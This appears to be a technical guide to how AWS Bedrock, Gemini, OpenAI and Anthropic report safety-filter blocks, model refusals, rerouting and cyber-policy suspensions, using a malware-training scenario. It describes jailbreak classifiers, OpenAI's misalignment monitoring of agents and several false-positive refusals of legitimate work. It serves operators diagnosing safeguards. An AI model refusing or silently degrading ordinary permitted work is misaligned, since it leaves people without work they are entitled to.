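An imposed guardrail can also cover text that the team meant to exempt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a Selective mode, in which the guardrail follows the caller's tags, such as `guardContent` blocks, and a Comprehensive mode, in which it checks everything. In Comprehensive mode, a system prompt that told the model to discuss malware could trigger a block by itself, and every user of the app would get the same refusal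 message.

Mistakes in the central settings produce errors instead of guardrail results. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that if an administrator enters a malformed guardrail ID, every Bedrock call across the target organisation will fail. Imposing a guardrail that contains an Automated Reasoning policy also causes failures, as does calling a model that does not support guardrails. The team sees a previously working app fail, with no `guardrail_intervened` to explain why.

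### When AWS or the model's maker intervenes

A guardrail trace covers only guardrails, whether the team or its organisation chose them. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes other refusals to the model's training, its maker's usage policies and Bedrock's own abuse detection. The post recommends checking the usage policies and testing several models on realistic data. It does not explain how to tell from a response which of these caused a refusal.

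The stop reason partly indicates whose filter acted. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists `content_filtered` and `guardrail_intervened` as separate values but defines neither. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, *Type Alias StopReason* describes the first as filtering by "safety mechanisms" and the second as intervention by a guardrail policy. `content_filtered` therefore most likely refers to a filter belonging to AWS or the model's maker, so the trace probably won't show the cause.

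A similar value appeared in responses from Titan, an earlier Amazon model. *AWS Bedrock Completion Reason*, a customer's post on AWS's community forum, reports that Titan responded to questions in Dutch with a stock apology and the completion reason `CONTENT_FILTERED`. The documentation the customer was using listed only `FINISHED` and `LENGTH`. Clients should be able to handle unrecognised values.

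Amazon's Nova models have a built-in filter with two quite different signals, which AWS's *Error handling* describes. If the filter blocks the prompt, the request fails with a `ValidationException`. Nova uses the same exception for ordinary mistakes, such as an unsupported temperature setting, so the operator has to read the message:

```
"This request has been blocked by our content filters. ..."
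```

If the filter blocks the answer, the request still succeeds, but the response has an `error` field containing "The generated text has been blocked by our content filters." An app that checks only for exceptions would miss it. In *The output is generated, but it is determined to be misaligned*, a customer extracting text from a large set of PDFs reported getting this message for pages with nothing objectionable on them. The message does not name a category, so it gave the customer little help in finding the cause.

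Claude models on Bedrock can return the same refusal fields as Anthropic's own API. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* includes a sample refusal with the category `cyber` and an explanation that cites Anthropic's Usage Policy, so the operator can see whose policy applied. However, the sample uses Anthropic's Messages format, and AWS's list of Converse stop reasons has no `refusal`. Converse might report the same event as `content_filtered`, but AWS's definitions do not confirm this. An operator who needs the category is safer calling Claude in the Messages format.

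These signals narrow down who acted:

| What the operator sees | Who probably intervened |
|---|---|
| `guardrail_intervened` | The operator's guardrail, or one its organisation imposed |
| `content_filtered` | AWS or the model's maker |
| A Nova `ValidationException` about content filters | AWS, on the prompt |
| A Nova `error` field about content filters | AWS, on the answer |
| `refusal` with `stop_details` | Anthropic |
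| An apology with `end_turn` and no match in the trace | The model itself, through its training |

### The malware question on Bedrock

Suppose the security-training company belongs to a larger group, and the group has imposed a guardrail with its misconduct filter at HIGH strength. The trainee asks how the malware sample spreads. The filter has only low confidence that this is misconduct, but at HIGH strength that is enough for a block. With tracing off, the hypothetical response would be:

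```
"content": [{"text": "This request is outside our usage policy."}],
"stopReason": "guardrail_intervened",
"usage": {"inputTokens": 0, "outputTokens": 0, "totalTokens": 0}
```

With tracing on, it could also include:

```
"trace": {"guardrail": {"inputAssessment": {"a1b2c3d4e5f6": {
  "contentPolicy": {"filters": [{"type": "MISCONDUCT", "confidence": "LOW",
    "filterStrength": "HIGH", "action": "BLOCKED"}]},
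  "appliedGuardrailDetails": {
    "guardrailOrigin": ["ORGANIZATION_ENFORCED"],
    "guardrailOwnership": "CROSS_ACCOUNT"}}}}}
```

The trace makes the biggest difference to the third and fifth questions:

| Question | Trace off | Trace on |
|---|---|---|
| Did something intervene? | Yes, a guardrail | Yes, a guardrail |
| At which stage? | Probably on the prompt, since the token counts are zero | On the prompt |
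| Under which rule? | Unknown | The misconduct filter, with low confidence; the words that triggered it are not given |
| What happened to the content? | Probably blocked, since the text reads like a preset message | Blocked |
| Whose setting was it? | Unknown, though the team may notice that it did not write the message | The parent group's |

With tracing off, the team might spend a day adjusting its own guardrail, which didn't cause the block. From the trace, the team would know to contact the group's administrators, who could lower the filter's strength or exclude the app's model from the imposed guardrail.

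The question might still fail after that. If the app uses Claude, Anthropic's classifiers could refuse it, and no guardrail setting would change the result. If it uses Nova, Amazon's built-in filter could block it, because malware falls under the filter's Security category. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*, customers with an approved business use can have the Security controls adjusted separately from the others. A company that trains security staff has a reasonable case for approval and would apply through its AWS account manager.

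## Gemini on Vertex AI: block reasons, safety ratings and filters that cannot be switched off

Operators can adjust some of the safety filters on Google's Gemini models, but only Google controls the rest. On current models the adjustable filters are off by default, and the API returns no safety scores while they are off. An operator who keeps the defaults therefore gets less safety information about an ordinary answer than on Azure OpenAI, which normally includes severity annotations.

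Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for hosting models. Its services are now part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to a notice on Google Cloud's *SafetySetting* page, though several Google pages still use the old name.

### Where a block appears

If a filter blocks the prompt, the response has a `promptFeedback` field with a `blockReason`. It has no `candidates`, the field that normally holds the model's answers. This sample comes from Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*:

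```
{"promptFeedback": {"blockReason": "PROHIBITED_CONTENT"},
 "usageMetadata": {"promptTokenCount": 7, "totalTokenCount": 7}}
```

If a filter blocks the answer, there is a candidate, but it has a `finishReason` and no `content`. Shortened and reordered, Google's sample looks like this:

```
{"candidates": [{"finishReason": "SAFETY",
   "safetyRatings": [
     {"category": "HARM_CATEGORY_DANGEROUS_CONTENT", "blocked": true,
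      "probability": "HIGH", "probabilityScore": 0.95422274,
      "severity": "HARM_SEVERITY_MEDIUM", "severityScore": 0.43398145},
     ...]}],
 "usageMetadata": {"promptTokenCount": 38, "totalTokenCount": 38}}
```

Azure OpenAI returns an error for a blocked prompt, but Gemini reports both kinds of block in the normal response format. An app that reads the first candidate's text without checking for a block may crash on the first sample and find no text in the second. The token counts don't distinguish the two samples, because both cover only the prompt.

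Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* treats `promptFeedback` as the sign of a blocked prompt. However, the filter guide shows an empty `promptFeedback` for a prompt that passed, so testing for `blockReason` is safer.

In a stream, `promptFeedback` comes only in the first chunk, according to Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*. A block on the answer can come later, in a chunk with no content, by which time the end user may have read the earlier chunks. An empty finish reason means only that the model has not finished.

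Operators who want to count blocks should record both fields themselves. Google introduced a log of every request in October 2026, but the announcement in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* lists items such as token counts, latency and error codes, and does not mention finish reasons or block reasons.

### Filters that the operator can set

The configurable filters cover four harm categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* states that they check only responses. So even at the strictest setting, Gemini receives the prompt and starts an answer before any of these filters acts.

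The operator chooses a threshold for each category:

| Threshold | What the filter blocks | Are ratings returned? |
|---|---|---|
| `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` | Low, medium and high scores | Yes |
| `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` | Medium and high scores | Yes |
| `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` | High scores | Yes |
| `BLOCK_NONE` | Nothing | Yes |
| `OFF` | Nothing | No |

`OFF` is the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model, including the Gemini 4 models that Google released in October and November 2026. Google Cloud announced no change to the default with those releases. A code sample in the filter guide still labels `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default. The label is probably left over from older models, since Google Cloud already described these filters as off by default in February 2025.

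Google restricts who can use `BLOCK_NONE`, which would otherwise be the natural way to preview a filter, much like annotate mode on Azure or detect mode on Bedrock. Operators without access can set `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, which returns ratings and blocks the least of the remaining options.

Google does not update the configurable filters for a model version it has already released. If a prompt that used to work starts failing with `SAFETY` on the same version, the cause is more likely a changed threshold or a different answer from the model.

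### How a score becomes a block

Each safety rating has two parts. *Probability* is how likely the text is to belong to the harm category, and *severity* is how harmful it would be. A mild insult might score high for probability of harassment and low for severity. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Google sorts them into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high.

The operator can choose between two blocking methods, `PROBABILITY` and `SEVERITY`. `PROBABILITY` uses only the probability score. `SEVERITY` uses both the probability and severity scores, and Google Cloud says the filter blocks when either one reaches the threshold. The dangerous-content rating in the sample above has high probability and medium severity, so `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` would block that answer under either method. A hate-speech rating in the same response has negligible probability and low severity, so with `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`,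 only the `SEVERITY` method would block on it.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method applies by default. The filter guide lists `SEVERITY`, while Google Cloud says the API uses the probability score. Google's web console uses only probability. An operator who tunes thresholds in the console and then deploys through the API could get different results, so it is worth naming the method in every request.

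Software should also compare the levels and ignore the numeric scores behind them. In Google's samples, a severity score of 0.22 counts as medium for harassment, but 0.28 counts as low for hate speech. The cut-offs presumably vary by category or model.

A fifth filter, the jailbreak classifier, does check prompts, but it is off until the operator sets a threshold for it. When it blocks a prompt, the block reason is `JAILBREAK`, and an accompanying safety rating gives the severity, or the probability if the operator has chosen the `PROBABILITY` method.

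The guide adds that the API returns this classifier's ratings even for prompts it does not block. It is unclear where those ratings would appear, because the API reference says `promptFeedback` is sent only when there are no candidates. An operator who wants to log jailbreak attempts without blocking them should first test where the ratings appear.

### What each code means for the operator

The first three columns below combine Google Cloud's API reference with its filter guide. The reference lists many more codes than the guide does. The answers in the last column are mostly inferences from the settings Google documents.

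| Code | Applies to | What the operator learns | Can the operator change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SAFETY` | Prompt or answer | A safety filter matched; on an answer, the ratings give the category | Yes for an answer, by loosening the threshold |
| `JAILBREAK` | Prompt | The prompt looked like an attempt to get around the model's rules | Yes, by adjusting the classifier or turning it off |
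| `BLOCKLIST` | Prompt or answer | The text contains a term on a configured blocklist | Probably, by editing the list |
| `MODEL_ARMOR` | Prompt or answer | Google's separate screening service blocked the text | Yes, if the operator controls that service's settings |
| `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Prompt or answer | The text may contain banned material, usually child sexual abuse material | No |
| `SPII` | Answer | The text may contain sensitive personal information | Not through a setting |
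| `RECITATION` | Answer | The text may repeat a source | Not through a setting |
| `IMAGE_SAFETY` | Prompt or image | The request or image may break safety policies | Sometimes, through safety settings |
| `IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Image | The image may contain banned material | Probably not |
| `IMAGE_RECITATION` | Image | The image may copy a source | Google documents no setting |
| `NO_IMAGE` | Image | The model should have made an image but didn't | Possibly, by rewording the prompt |
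| `OTHER`, `IMAGE_OTHER` | Prompt or answer; image | Very little | Unknown |

Some other finish reasons are unrelated to safety. `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, for example, means the model made a mistake when calling a tool. An app that treats every finish reason except `STOP` as a safety block will misreport these.

The fixed filters stay on when the configurable ones are turned off. The filter guide lists child sexual abuse material and personal information as the content they cover, and Google Cloud's safety overview adds recitation. An operator can still avoid some of these blocks. An app that summarises personnel files might avoid `SPII` by removing personal details from the files before sending them, and one that keeps getting `RECITATION` could ask for a summary instead of a quotation.

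Google says that `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` "usually" means child sexual abuse material, but no documented field separates those cases from the rest. An app should therefore not rely on this code alone to tell an end user that they asked for such material.

`MODEL_ARMOR` identifies the service that acted but not the rule that matched. Model Armor is a paid product that screens prompts and answers for attacks, harmful content and sensitive data. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes settings for a whole project as well as templates for single requests, so another team may have set the rule, as with an imposed guardrail on Bedrock. The operator has to enable Cloud Logging to see the screening results.

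Client software may not support every code. In May 2026, the list of block reasons for Google's Ruby library in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* omitted `JAILBREAK` and `IMAGE_SAFETY`. At least one gateway (software that sits between an app and several providers) needed a fix before it passed on Google's codes correctly.

### Google's filter on Claude models

Google also hosts Anthropic's Claude models and checks the images in requests to them for suspected child sexual abuse material. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes this filter as separate from Anthropic's own. When the filter blocks a request, the response has status 200 and contains Google's `promptFeedback` field. In a stream, the block appears as a `vertex-block-event` event.

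An app written only for Anthropic's format would probably not recognise either signal. The non-streamed sample spells the value `PROHIBTED_CONTENT`, without the second "I", while the streamed sample spells it correctly. This may just be a typo in the documentation, but checking that `blockReason` is present works with either spelling.

### OTHER as a catch-all

`OTHER` is the least useful of the common codes. Google Cloud says a prompt may receive it because of the prompt's language or because of "other harmful content". A harmless question in an unsupported language and a harmful one in English could therefore produce the same code, even though the app could translate the first and should probably leave the second blocked.

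Two optional fields, `blockReasonMessage` for prompts and `finishMessage` for answers, can hold a readable explanation. They are worth logging, though the examples in Google's filter guide don't include them. If they are missing, the operator can send a short, harmless prompt in the same language. If that fails too, the language is the more likely cause. If it works, sending the original prompt in parts may show which part causes the block. Saving the `responseId` also helps, because it identifies the response if the operator needs to ask Google about it.

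### Missing images

Imagen, Google's older family of image models, could leave out blocked images without reporting them. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives the example of a request for four images, two of which the filter blocks. By default, the response contains only the two that passed:

```
"predictions": [
  {"mimeType": "image/png", "bytesBase64Encoded": "..."},
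  {"mimeType": "image/png", "bytesBase64Encoded": "..."}]
```

The only sign of a block is that there are fewer images than the operator requested. To get a reason, the operator has to set `includeRaiReason` to true ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"). On some model versions, the response then has one extra entry for each missing image:

```
{"raiFilteredReason": "56562880"},
{"raiFilteredReason": "56562880"}
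```

Google's table of codes lists 56562880 as violence in the output image. Other versions return one sentence about both images, and the sample includes no category. A blocked prompt is easier to notice because it causes a 400 error.

A response can even contain no images. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, ApsidD reported this for a prompt about one country's president meeting another's, although a prompt for a single president worked. ApsidD concluded that the first prompt had broken a rule, which is plausible, but the response included no reason.

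Even when a developer requests the reason for a block, the response may identify the category without making clear whether the filter acted on the prompt or the images. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer set `includeRaiReason` to true and asked for a close-up of "John Smith", a man in a sharp suit. The developer had chosen the `block_only_high` setting but still got an error with the code 29310472. In Google's table, that code means a celebrity in the *prompt*, but according to the error message, Google had filtered out all the *images*.

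This problem now matters mainly for older code and logs. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, from Google's app-development platform Firebase, gave 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models. The Gemini image models that replace them return one image per request, so a blocked image can't go unnoticed among several.

Gemini also distinguishes most filter blocks from refusals by the model. Google Cloud explains that a filter produces a block reason or a finish reason such as `IMAGE_SAFETY`. If the model refuses, it usually replies with text, and the finish reason is `STOP`. An app should check that the response contains an image before treating `STOP` as a success. Checking only for `NO_IMAGE`, as Firebase's Kotlin sample does, does not identify filter blocks or model refusals.

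The API reference also lists a field, `overwrittenThreshold`, that reports when Google has replaced the operator's threshold. This happens if Gemini 2.0 detects minors in an image it has made and the operator's threshold is lower than Google requires.

### Rewritten image prompts

Imagen also rewrote prompts by default on several versions, including all three Imagen 4 models. The rewriting was meant to improve images rather than enforce safety, but it left operators with a similar gap. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows the tool expanding an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes to more than 100 words. The response includes the new text in a `prompt` field beside the image.

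Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. For longer prompts, the operator can't see the text the model received, which makes an unexpected image or block harder to explain. Setting `enhancePrompt` to false turns off the rewriting. Gemini's response format has no field for a rewritten prompt.

### The malware question on Gemini

With the default settings, the configurable filters would not block the trainee's question or the answer. Suppose, though, that the training company has set dangerous content to `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE`. Gemini starts to explain how the malware spreads, and the filter mistakes the explanation for help with an attack. The hypothetical response would include:

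```
"candidates": [{"finishReason": "SAFETY",
  "safetyRatings": [{"category": "HARM_CATEGORY_DANGEROUS_CONTENT",
    "probability": "MEDIUM", "severity": "HARM_SEVERITY_LOW",
    "blocked": true}]}]
```

The operator could answer the five questions as follows:

1. **Did something intervene?** Yes. `SAFETY` means that a filter stopped the answer.
2. **At which stage?** On the answer, because the response has a candidate and no `blockReason`.
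3. **Under which rule?** The dangerous-content filter. The ratings do not identify the words that triggered it.
4. **What happened to the content?** Google removed it from the response. If the app was streaming, the trainee may have seen the beginning.
5. **Whose setting was it?** Almost certainly the company's own. The filter is off by default on current models, so someone must have set a threshold, though the response does not give its value.

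The company could change the threshold to `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`. The same answer would then pass under both blocking methods, because neither its probability nor its severity is high.

The model might still refuse or leave out the technical detail, with the finish reason `STOP`. In that case the threshold makes no difference, and the ratings would show only that the refusal is harmless. The company could apply for one of Google's "cyber-permissive" models, such as the version of Gemini 4 Neon that Google Cloud released on 23 November 2026. Google offers these models for defensive security work to customers it has approved through its Fairwind Program.

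Approval would not necessarily exempt the company from abuse monitoring. Since 11 November 2026, though, operators have been able to send Google a safety identifier for each end user, as they can with OpenAI.

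## OpenAI's own API: refusal fields, delayed streams, policy errors and rerouting

On Gemini, a refusal written by the model usually looks like any other text answer. OpenAI's API has a separate field for such refusals, so an operator can sometimes tell them apart from filter blocks. OpenAI's newer safety checks are harder to interpret, since they can slow a response without explanation or cut off access because of earlier requests.

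### Fields for filters and refusals

OpenAI has two main interfaces for text, the older Chat Completions API and the Responses API. Each has one field for filter blocks and another for refusals:

| What happened | Chat Completions | Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removed content | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | `incomplete_details.reason` is `content_filter` |
| The model refused | The message has text in `refusal`, next to `content` | The message has a content part of type `refusal` |

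OpenAI defines the finish reason `content_filter` as content omitted because of a flag from its filters. *Get a model response*, part of OpenAI's Responses API reference, describes the `refusal` part as a refusal "from the model". OpenAI's Python library supports this. Its code, as reproduced in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for openai.types.chat.chat_completion*, includes the log probability of each refusal token, a measure of how likely the model was to choose that token. A filter's preset message would have no log probabilities, so the `refusal` field almost certainly marks a trained refusal.

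In the Responses API, the two cases might look like this:

```
filter:  "status": "incomplete",
         "incomplete_details": {"reason": "content_filter"}

model:   "status": "completed",
         "content": [{"type": "refusal", "refusal": "I can't help with that."}]
```

Unlike Azure's annotations, neither field names a category of harm. Operators can request moderation scores with the answer, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, but a high score in one category would not prove that this category caused a block.

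An empty `refusal` field does not prove that the model complied, because in an ordinary chat a refusal or softened answer can still arrive as normal text. *Add refusal* (qhenkart, 2024), which proposed the field for a client library, noted that OpenAI added it with Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a format the operator has defined. A refusal would not fit that format, so it needs its own field.

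A response can lack text even when no filter acted. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes responses in which the model used its whole token allowance on reasoning and never wrote a message. The status was `incomplete`, as it would be after a filter block, but the reason was `max_output_tokens`, which the operator could fix by raising the token limit.

If generation fails altogether, the Responses API returns an `error` object with a code. Several codes, including `bio_policy`, `misalignment_policy_violation` and `image_content_policy_violation`, appear to concern safety, but the reference doesn't define them. It also lists `invalid_prompt`, which could mean a formatting mistake or a policy problem, so the operator should log the accompanying message too.

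### Checks that delay a response

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it added checks intended to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. The mildest action OpenAI describes is delaying a streamed response while it runs additional checks, which it can do when a user may be violating its policies. Streaming begins if the response passes; otherwise, the request stops and no tokens appear.

A held stream is tidier for the end user than a late block on Azure, because the app has no text to remove from the screen. But the operator gets less information. OpenAI does not describe a field that reports the delay or say what the app receives when a held stream fails.

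An operator can learn almost nothing from a delay alone, because a busy server or a model reasoning for longer than usual can cause the same delay. Even if the operator could confirm that a check had occurred, the current question might not have triggered it, because it may be one of OpenAI's account-wide checks. OpenAI says new risky activity can extend account-wide checking, so the checking period has no fixed length.

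Operators can get better evidence by recording the time to the first token for each model and end user. If one user's requests are consistently slower than similar requests from others, a check on that user is a reasonable guess. If every request is slow, the cause could be an account-wide check or an overloaded server, and OpenAI's status page may help distinguish the two.

If the app times out after 20 seconds and retries, it may abandon a response that was about to pass the check and start another check. OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner during the wait. The app should record whether a stream without text ended with an error, a normal close or the app's own timeout.

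### The cyber_policy error

OpenAI applies additional safeguards to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. These models include GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. When the safeguards limit a request or an account, the API returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`.

The meaning of this error depends partly on whether the customer has *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep the customer's prompts and answers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes these differences:

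| What OpenAI detects | Customer without zero data retention | Customer with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious request | No `cyber_policy` error described | May return `cyber_policy` for that request, even partway through a stream |
| Suspicious activity above a threshold | May suspend access and return `cyber_policy` | May limit access in a similar way |

OpenAI does not explain the difference. It probably relies more on immediate checks for customers with zero data retention because it has no stored conversations to review later.

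For most customers, then, `cyber_policy` means that they have lost access because of earlier activity, and rewording the latest prompt will not help. A customer with zero data retention can't tell from the code alone whether OpenAI stopped one request or suspended access. Sending a plainly harmless request to the same model for the same end user should help distinguish the two. If it works, OpenAI probably stopped only the earlier request.

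The suspension applies to the models these safeguards cover, so the operator can presumably keep using others. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period, and customers who need access sooner can appeal to its support team.

Developers can easily overlook the `cyber_policy` code because it is missing from the list of error codes in the Responses API reference, and OpenAI's general error guide covers billing, rate limits and outages but no safety codes. An app should not automatically retry after this error.

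### One user or the whole organisation

OpenAI may temporarily suspend an entire organisation's access to the cyber-capable models if the operator does not send a `safety_identifier`. If the operator sends a different identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

The identifier is a short string in the request:

```
"safety_identifier": "user_123456"
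```

OpenAI recommends hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. The operator can use a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. If the operator sent the same value for all users, OpenAI could not tell them apart.

Identifiers do not carry over between APIs, so an app that uses both the Responses API and the Images API has to send the same value to each. The Realtime API, which handles live sessions, takes it in a header called `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier`.

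Some blocks on individual users are more severe than a cyber suspension. OpenAI blocks a user's identifier from its models after what it considers a high-confidence violation, and later requests with that identifier return an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI says it currently restricts or blocks identifiers for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that it cannot unblock an individual identifier. The app therefore needs a different message for these users than for those whose access may return in a week.

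OpenAI also expects operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If the identifier is a hashed email address, a new address produces a new identifier, so the operator may need another way to recognise the person.

Developers may receive a warning without learning what to change. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer building ordinary business software with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported appealing a warning and getting a reply that did not identify the prompt, the relevant part of the policy or what to avoid in future. An operator that logs its own requests, with times and request IDs, can at least search them for a possible cause.

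### Errors that stop an agent

OpenAI returns a more detailed error when it suspects that an agent has misunderstood its instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, particularly when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says the system applies to Astra, OpenAI's flagship line of models.

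If the system blocks a request before streaming begins, the API returns status 403. The general error guide lists 403 for requests from unsupported countries, so the operator needs to read the code. A hypothetical error could include:

```
"code": "misalignment_policy_violation",
"misalignment": {
  "error_type": "potentially_unintended_data_transfer",
  "detailed_explanation": "..."}
```

This gives the operator a category and sometimes an explanation, which is more than `cyber_policy` offers. Customers with zero data retention may get no detailed explanation. A flag does not mean the end user broke a rule, so the app should ask for a review of the agent's work instead of accusing the user.

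OpenAI runs this monitoring on Astra requests in the Responses API, but not on Chat Completions. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the app uses persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction, because these features let OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation.

In other monitored conversations, the only signal may be an alert that OpenAI sends separately from the response. Operators can receive this alert through a *webhook*, a message sent to their server. The webhook, `safety.alert.created`, contains only an ID, which the operator uses to retrieve the alert and find the affected request.

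An alert can arrive after the agent has acted. If the alert's `request_paused` field is true, OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped, and the block does not undo anything the agent did. The operator still has to check its own systems for deleted files or transferred data.

### The Codex rerouting of February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI began sending some Codex traffic to a different model from the one the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, warned that automated monitors on the new GPT-5.3-Codex might affect legitimate security work, but did not mention a change of model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when the monitors classified traffic as high-risk, OpenAI sent it to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity tasks.

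One subscriber found the change by reading the logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, the subscriber described Codex becoming much slower and feeling different during the afternoon of 12 February. The log, shortened, showed:

```
"status": "completed", "error": null, "incomplete_details": null,
"model": "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11"
```

Every field except `model` looked normal. The log contained no explanation for the change, but the timing and the pair of models match the rerouting that OpenAI described.

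Software that checks for rerouting should allow for dates in model names. A request for `gpt-5.2` might return `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, a dated version of the same model, and an exact comparison of the two names would wrongly report this as rerouting.

Customers who called GPT-5.3-Codex through the API faced a different safeguard. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes OpenAI documentation that describes a temporary loss of access and a `cyber_policy` error. Losing access this way is more disruptive than getting an answer from a weaker model, but much easier to detect.

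### How the notices caught up

Users began to notice the rerouting before OpenAI had finished adding notifications. At first, only an alpha version of the Codex command-line tool displayed them, and OpenAI promised to add them to all clients "in the next few days".

OpenAI also added an event that other software could read. The code change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, defines the event's fields. For the February case, the event would look like this, with its two conversation IDs left out:

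```
"method": "model/rerouted",
"params": {"fromModel": "gpt-5.3-codex", "toModel": "gpt-5.2",
           "reason": "highRiskCyberActivity"}
```

The event includes both the change of model and the reason for it, so a client can explain the switch to the user. OpenAI designed the event to cover other causes later, such as capacity planning, so clients should read `reason` before telling a user that a safety system was responsible.

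It is unclear when all Codex clients began showing the rerouting notice. OpenAI's guide says the notice appears in the command-line tool and "soon all surfaces", but gives no date. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post from April, describes a notice in both the command-line tool and the app, but the banner it quotes warns of slower responses and does not mention another model. OpenAI later listed similar wording as an older notice for additional checks, so the banner is weak evidence that the rerouting notice had reached every client.

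Vaughan also cites a user who was reorganising interface code, with no security-related prompts, when the work was flagged. A false positive like this is hard to diagnose without a notice, because the user has no reason to suspect a cybersecurity filter.

For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI replaced automatic rerouting with a check that holds the response. Codex displays a message during the check, then either continues the answer or displays "This content can't be shown". While waiting, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use this check.

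OpenAI states that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control". That covers the retry button, but not every possible form of rerouting. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later and shorter version of OpenAI's help page, does not mention the retry option, so it is still worth recording the model name. Rerouting between the original pair, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, can no longer occur for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, because OpenAI has retired both models there.

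The new approach makes a failed check more visible to Codex users. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher quotes a message that identifies biological research as the sensitive area and mentions Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme for approved users. The researcher reports getting it even when debugging code or summarising results. The message doesn't explain what made those tasks look dangerous.

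### The malware question on OpenAI's API

Suppose the security-training company uses a model that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity, and has zero data retention. The trainee asks how the malware sample spreads. The answer starts to stream, and then OpenAI's safeguards stop it. Shortened, the hypothetical stream would contain:

```
"delta": "This worm spreads by"
"delta": " scanning the network for"
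"error": {"code": "cyber_policy", ...}
```

The company would learn much less if OpenAI only delayed the answer:

| Question | `cyber_policy` during the stream | A long wait, then a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did something intervene? | Yes | Unknown |
| At which stage? | After the answer had started, though the question may have been the cause | Unknown; any check held the answer before the trainee saw it |
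| Under which rule? | OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards; the response does not identify the words that triggered them | Unknown |
| What happened to the content? | OpenAI cut it off, and the trainee may have seen the beginning | The trainee received it |
| Whose setting was it? | OpenAI's | OpenAI's, if there was a check |

The error probably concerns only this request, because a suspended account would be unlikely to get the start of an answer. The app should remove the partial text or mark it as incomplete. It could then suggest a narrower question about detecting the malware, although OpenAI warns that rewording does not guarantee an answer.

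The company should also send a separate safety identifier for each trainee, so that a few false positives are less likely to cut off everyone.

The company could apply for Trusted Access as well. If OpenAI approves it, the `access_programs.cyber` field in each response shows which access level applied:

```
"access_programs": {"cyber": "standard"}
```

Once a company is approved for the programme's Daybreak Blue level, the value should be `daybreak_blue`. If it is still `standard`, the company may have sent the request from a project or to a model that the approval does not cover.

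Approval may not cover trainees who work for the company's customers. For managed workspaces, OpenAI limits Trusted Access to approved internal users and does not let companies extend it to customers or third parties. API approval applies to a specific organisation and project, so the company should ask whether it covers outside trainees before building the product around it.

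## Anthropic's API: refusal categories and visible fallback

Fallback on Anthropic's API happens only if the operator has set it up, unlike OpenAI's rerouting of Codex traffic. The response usually records the switch in three places. Refusals without fallback now also include a category, but for about a year they came with no explanation.

### The first version, in 2025

Anthropic introduced the stop reason `refusal` with its Claude 4 models in 2025. The first sample, shortened and reordered, shows an answer that breaks off in the middle of a sentence:

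```
"stop_reason": "refusal",
"usage": {"input_tokens": 564, "output_tokens": 22},
"content": [{"text": "I would be happy to assist you. You can ", ...}]
```

Anthropic gave no reason for the refusal, told operators to write their own message for the end user, and charged for the text generated up to that point. Operators also had to remove or change the refused message before continuing the conversation, because leaving it in the history would lead to more refusals. Zed (2025), which makes a code editor, added support for the new stop reason on 23 May 2025.

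A year later, the API response still included no explanation for a refusal. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, whose code samples use a model from April 2026, suggested that operators who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try switching manually to Claude Haiku 4.5, which had different usage restrictions.

Anthropic documented the `stop_details` field on 28 May 2026, with the categories `cyber` and `bio`, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). It added `reasoning_extraction` on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic later added `frontier_llm`, after first announcing a safeguard in that area designed to give no signal.

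### What a refusal contains now

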